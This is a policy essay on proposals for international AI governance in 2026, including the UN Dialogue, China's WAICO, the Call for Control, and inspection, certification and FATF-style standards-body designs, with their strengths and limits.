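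The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet next in New York in May 2027. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said 111 of the countries at the first session had never taken part in a debate on AI. The Dialogue makes no binding decisions. Its two chairs write a summary, and next year's chairs will also consult governments on which areas of AI governance should come first.

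A General Assembly mandate gives the panel less security than it might seem to. The UN secretariat has to support the panel from existing resources. According to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue both bodies during a review in the session that opens in September 2027, before the current panel members' terms end in February 2029. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel notes that the Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus. Six months later, it had to vote on the members, and the United States objected.

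### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier proposed this organisation, known as WAICO, in July 2025. No country had formally announced that it would join until 29 signed the founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Others soon followed. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists 37 members, mostly in Asia and Africa, including Indonesia, South Africa and Iran. The list doesn't include the United States, India, Japan or any EU country, so China is the only member with leading AI developers.

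The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) reviews the treaty article by article. WAICO is meant to widen access to AI, match countries that need the technology with countries that can supply it, and coordinate national strategies and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI. Its stated purposes include addressing the risks of AI, but its listed functions include no inspections, audits or penalties. In July Xinhua reported that membership would not unnecessarily restrict a country's AI development.

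A council of all the members decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must attend. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and 18 votes could then pass a decision. Members' annual payments follow the scale that the Universal Postal Union uses. Companies and individuals can also give money if the council approves. Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

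The treaty takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 to ratify, which left two more ratifications needed.

Magliveras worries about this low threshold because WAICO could begin with only China and two small partners. Two of the three could then hold a meeting and, if they agreed, make decisions for all three. That would be awkward for a body with "World" in its name, so China will probably press other signatories to ratify soon.

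WAICO is independent of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), but Guterres attended the signing. He called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. Members could adopt these standards without being obliged to. If Chinese companies supply the models and Chinese experts train the regulators, Chinese test methods will often be the most convenient available, much as the OECD's model was for countries writing tax treaties.

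### What governments asked for in late 2026

Norway and Finland led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which appeared on 21 September 2026 as leaders gathered at the UN. The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which includes the text. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. By November the number of states had risen to 32, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

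The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. This is the most ambitious request that a large group of governments has made, but agreeing to "explore" an institution would not commit anyone to building one. The leaders do not define the thresholds or suggest who would measure them.

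Singapore went a little further five days later. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). He thought it was too late to ask for a halt to development because of the money at stake and the rivalry between the great powers.

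A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, and leaves the demanding obligations to later agreements. Reluctant governments can join early because they take on few obligations at first. This approach can also be very slow. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with its binding targets, in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005. On that timetable, an AI convention adopted in 2027 would produce its first binding limits in 2040. The United States ratified the climate convention, never ratified Kyoto, and announced in January 2026 that it would leave the convention too.

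The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

Balakrishnan said that the world might also need an institution that does for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA do in their fields. The telecommunication union coordinates technical standards and has no inspectors, while the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities. By naming both, Singapore left open whether an AI body would carry out inspections, which is the question governments would find hardest to settle.

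Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, then held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked governments to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the closing press conference, he more cautiously asked them to "begin discussions", dpa-AFX reports.

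The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Governments would use common terms and comparable assessments, share lessons from serious incidents, and get help testing models in local conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). To pay for this help, Guterres wants a fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion. The hosts' declaration named no donors. Berliner Zeitung also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although an American diplomat and Chinese experts were due to attend. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how strongly to pursue the plan.

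### The American and Chinese positions

When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, the American representative said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Inquirer. The panel has no authority over anyone, so an agency with inspectors would presumably meet much stronger resistance. The Brussels Times reports that in September Donald Trump and a group of AI executives reached an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

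American policy is less hostile to international bodies in other fields. The United States belongs to the IAEA and ICAO, and it helped create the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It had great influence in all three from the start, and they mostly constrained other countries, whereas an AI body would constrain American companies first.

China favours cooperation through the UN and its own organisation, WAICO. SESEC traces this position to the 2023 initiative, which stressed that national sovereignty should be respected and that AI is a public good developing countries should share. This makes China the easier of the two to bring into an international organisation, but WAICO requires very little of its members. Neither government has offered to let foreign inspectors into its developers' data centres.

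### An agency with inspectors

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful systems. The agency would cover projects above a certain level of ability or computing power. It could inspect them, require audits and restrict how companies used the models.

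Like nuclear inspectors, who measure nuclear material, AI inspectors would need something physical to count. The best candidate is the specialised chips used to train large models, because a few companies make them and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors might check these chips. Each chip would occasionally store a record of the model it was training, and its owner would keep a fuller account of each training run, including the data and code. Inspectors would compare the records on a sample of chips with the owner's account, and repeat short stretches of the training to check that the results matched. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

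Inspectors could learn a lot from a small sample. If a company used a fraction f of its chips for a forbidden training run and inspectors checked n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of them would be about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 2,000 of them, or 2%. Checking 100 chips would catch it about 87% of the time, and checking 200 about 98% of the time. This assumes the records are hard to fake and inspectors know about every chip. If the 2,000 chips were in an undeclared building, sampling at the declared one would not find them. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq before 1991.

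A limit on computing power would also need constant revision. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year. After three years, developers would need only one twenty-seventh as much, and a threshold that once covered a handful of companies would miss most of the projects it was meant to cover. If the agency kept lowering the threshold, it would have to inspect many more sites.

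Copying is a harder problem because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. Inspectors could confirm that a company had trained a model as it claimed, kept it on secure computers and tested it before release, but they could never rule out a copy elsewhere. An inspection agency would therefore be most useful before and during training, and of little use once somebody had stolen or published a model. Running a large model for many users still takes a lot of chips, so inspectors might notice a stolen copy in heavy use, but they would probably miss a small group using one for a single attack.

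### Objections to the nuclear comparison

A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls nuclear arms control the wrong analogy. Governments ran nuclear weapons programmes at identifiable sites and others could detect their tests, whereas private companies develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure spread around the world.

The private ownership of AI companies is less of a barrier to international inspection than it seems. The IAEA does much of its work at power stations, some of them privately owned, and it can enter because the government has agreed by treaty to let it in. An American law could require OpenAI to admit inspectors in the same way. The obstacle is persuading the American government to want such a law.

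The point about detection is stronger, but it applies more to data centres than to what they are used for. A data centre for training frontier models uses as much electricity as a city, and other countries can see it from space, but they cannot tell whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving a search engine. The fuel for most nuclear power stations contains 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90%, so inspectors can tell from a sample whether material is suitable for a bomb. AI has no comparable measurement, because a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

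Some defenders of the comparison argue that the IAEA is useful even though its inspections are incomplete, and this seems right. An AI agency could make a large secret project more expensive and more likely to leak, even if it missed some small ones. But the IAEA could rely at first on countries' need for American fuel and reactors, and nobody has similar leverage over the countries with the chips and the models.

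### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, roughly as ICAO audits them. It would set minimum standards for how governments regulate AI, examine each country's laws and regulators, and publish whether the country met the standards. National regulators would deal with the companies, so developers would not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors.

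Certification would matter because member states would pass laws against importing products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and against exporting chips and other essential inputs to those countries. If a government refused to regulate its developers, they would lose customers and supplies. This answers a concern raised in the Fortune commentary that no government can credibly restrain its own companies while a rival's remain free, since the rival's companies would lose business too.

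The import ban would be difficult to apply. A customs officer can turn away an uncertified aircraft, but cannot tell from inspecting a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to help design its parts. Members could start with direct sales of AI services, which are easier to identify, but they would then miss much of the trade the ban was meant to affect.

The trade penalty also works only above a certain size. Suppose meeting the standards would cost a country's developers $4 billion a year, and they earn a 5% profit on sales to member countries. Exclusion would cost them more than complying only if those sales exceeded $80 billion, because 5% of $80 billion is $4 billion. A club of small countries might account for $10 billion of sales and would have almost no influence. If the EU joined and took the total to $100 billion, complying would become cheaper. The first members would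 therefore have to give up useful products for some time before their ban had much effect on anyone else.

### How a paragraph became the Financial Action Task Force

At their Paris summit in July 1989, the G7 leaders included a short paragraph in their declaration calling for a task force on money laundering. It would include their own countries and others with an interest, and report by the following April. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had 16 members and no treaty, and it delivered 40 recommendations on time. It recommended, for example, that governments make money laundering a crime and have banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

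FATF's members then began to assess each other. Experts from several countries examined another member's laws and visited its officials, and all the members discussed the report. FATF also encouraged regional bodies that did the same for countries outside its membership. It adopted new recommendations on the financing of terrorism only seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

FATF began naming countries in June 2000, almost eleven years after its founding. Its first list of "non-cooperative" jurisdictions had 15 entries, including Russia, Israel, Panama and the Philippines. Russia passed new laws, came off the list in 2002 and joined FATF the next year. The list was unpopular, especially among countries that had no say in it, and FATF had emptied it by 2006. It later developed the two lists it uses now. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan for fixing their weaknesses.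 FATF tells its members to demand extra checks or stronger measures for countries on the black list, such as North Korea and Iran.

Banks do most of the enforcement. Trager (2026) explains in *Foreign Affairs* that a bank that mishandles a risky customer may face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to make payments in dollars. Many banks find it safer to avoid listed countries altogether. In an IMF paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that foreign capital inflows were lower by an average of 7.6% of GDP in countries on the grey list. The figure is uncertain because countries with weak controls often have other problems that put off investors, but even half that loss would concern a finance minister.

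FATF now has 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. For its first thirty years, it operated without a treaty and under a mandate that ministers renewed for limited periods. They made the mandate permanent in 2019.

### What critics say about the task force

FATF has clearly changed laws, but its effect on crime is much less certain. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs over a hundred times more than the authorities recover. These estimates depend on guesses about the size of criminal profits and leave out crimes people never attempted because the money would be hard to hide, but they are still far from showing that the system succeeds.

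Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested compliance for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as customers, they emailed thousands of firms in more than 180 countries and asked to set up a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the replies lacked the request for proper identification that international rules required. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Small islands had passed strict laws and applied them because they had more to fear from the lists than powerful countries did.

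FATF's assessors gave the United States their lowest rating in 2016 for its rules on identifying company owners, but FATF never put the country on its grey list, as it did South Africa, Turkey and the Philippines. Critics also object that a body of 40 members makes rules for about 200 jurisdictions. Banks sometimes cut off charities and migrants' payments to their families because checking them costs more than the banks earn from them. Some governments have used rules against terrorist financing to harass independent groups. FATF acknowledged these problems in 2021 and began to study them.

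These criticisms matter for AI because the main danger comes from a few powerful countries. A list that works on Panama but not on the United States may still reduce money laundering a little, since criminals use both countries. An AI body that could discipline only countries without frontier developers would do almost nothing about frontier development, though it might keep those countries from becoming refuges for companies trying to avoid regulation.

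### A standards body founded by declaration

Trager's article, published on 3 December 2026, keeps the main idea of the 2023 paper and adds a quick way to start. He thinks a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development is unlikely for now. He thinks governments could instead found a standards body within months through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, as the G7 did with FATF.

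The members would then agree on standards. Trager suggests banning the development of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and requiring companies to accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations. Governments would allow AI systems to develop their successors with little human involvement only under strict supervision, and only if someone could stop the process. The body would certify countries that met the standards and identify those that did not. It would ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries.

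Trager argues that adoption would be easy to verify. American laws and executive orders are public, so checking whether companies in California must report incidents would not require inspectors. He is right about the laws, but they don't show what regulators do in practice. FATF learned this and in 2013 started to assess how well countries' rules worked as well as whether they existed. In ICAO's audits, states similarly score better on their aviation laws than on getting safety problems fixed. Trager would also collect data from the companies that supply computing power, and information directly from leading developers. This would reveal far more than the laws do, but governments and companies would have more reason to withhold it.

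The United States would not meet his standards today because its developers give federal testers access only voluntarily. Members of a body applying those standards could wait for Congress to legislate, weaken the standards or refuse to certify the country they most need. FATF faced a milder version of this choice and left the United States off its lists.

The leverage would also be weaker in a dispute than it appears. Trager points out that several American allies supply essential parts of the chip industry. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips; Germany makes their optics; South Korea makes memory; and Japan and Taiwan supply materials. Together they could in principle stop any country, including the United States, from expanding its computing power. But the Dutch machines contain American components, the United States has its own export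 controls, and all five allies depend on it for their defence, so they are far more likely to use this power alongside the United States than against it.

Trager expects both powers to join, particularly if their trading partners do, but that may be too optimistic. FATF's lists have force largely because banks everywhere need dollars and the American government was willing to use that dependence. The United States also has the most leverage in AI, through its chips, cloud companies and models. If it stayed out, the new body would resemble a FATF whose members could not threaten anyone's access to dollars.

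The EU market is the best alternative source of pressure. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call to gain access to markets.

### Who would have to join

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes a more modest case for action by middle powers. They cannot enforce a pause in AI development, but they can convene meetings and draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other. The signatories of the Call for Control are an obvious group to start with, but of the five chip suppliers that Trager names, only the Netherlands and Germany were among the first to sign.

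Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, but including Taiwan in an international AI body would be difficult because it is not a UN member and China would object to its joining any organisation as a state. Financial regulators avoided this problem by including Taiwan in FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific as a jurisdiction, under the name "Chinese Taipei". An AI body founded by declaration could copy this arrangement more easily than one founded by a UN treaty.

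The table compares the designs on the assumption that each worked roughly as its supporters intend.

| | Inspection agency | Certification of states | Standards body founded by declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | The United States and China | Large markets and the main chip suppliers | A small group could start; large markets and suppliers must follow |
| What it could verify | Chips and training runs at declared sites | Laws and the work of regulators | Laws at first; later, data from cloud companies and developers |
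| What it could not verify | Hidden chips, stolen copies | What companies do in private | Anything that companies or governments withhold |
| What would hold members in | Supplies of chips, if exporters insist | Access to markets and chips | The same, but with no legal duty to impose the penalties |
| Time to set up | Probably many years | Several years | Months to found, years to gain influence |

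A declaration can set up a body faster than a treaty can, but governments can then leave it as easily as they joined. FATF survived this weakness because banks kept avoiding the countries it listed, whatever individual ministers thought. No industry yet has a similar reason to enforce an AI list. Insurers and cloud companies might gain one if courts made them pay for harm done by badly tested models.

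### Building on existing agreements

The network of national AI institutes could supply much of what a standards body needs. Its guidance on evaluations could be the first draft of a testing standard, and staff from one institute could help assess another country's regulator, as FATF's members do. The institutes would also bring experience that a new secretariat would lack. The network includes the United States but not China, so China would want changes to any standard the network had written without it. China may by then be promoting WAICO's standards, and countries that belonged to both bodies could choose whichever standards were easier to meet.

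Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO treaty and the Call for Control, so some governments apparently see no conflict between the two approaches. WAICO also leaves its members free to work with others. The most practical link might be an agreement between the two bodies to accept certain tests done under each other's rules. They could start with tests that reveal few secrets, such as tests of how well safeguards work in different languages.

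The bilateral agreements between allies would be harder for an international agency to absorb. The US-UK memorandum allows the institutes to share information only as far as laws and contracts permit, so neither could pass a developer's confidential results to the agency without the developer consenting again. Developers would probably refuse if Chinese officials could read the results. The agency could instead accept a short joint statement that two institutes had tested a model and found it within the agreed limits. Other members would then have to trust the two institutes, much as foreign aviation regulators trusted the FAA over the 737 MAX.

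Chip exports offer a closer parallel to the way the IAEA took over American inspections. The United States already attaches conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips, when it licenses sales of advanced chips to some countries. It could ask an international agency to check that buyers meet those conditions, as it asked the IAEA to check the reactors it had supplied to Japan. The buyers would have a reason to accept inspectors, and the agency could gain experience before anyone asked it to inspect the United States or China. But the agency would still begin with the countries that matter least for frontier AI, and American officials may prefer to do the checks themselves.

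An incident hotline would be the easiest part of a bilateral agreement to connect to an international body. The United States and China could keep their own channel and send a copy of any alert that affected a third country to a common contact point, as governments can under the nuclear notification convention. The contact point would need only a few staff, and neither country would have to admit inspectors to its data centres.

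In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expected several overlapping institutions to emerge rather than a single agency, and so far this has happened. A standards body would fit into this arrangement more easily than an inspection agency because it could use the other institutions' work without needing authority over them. Inspectors would need a legal right of entry, which none of the existing bodies can give them.
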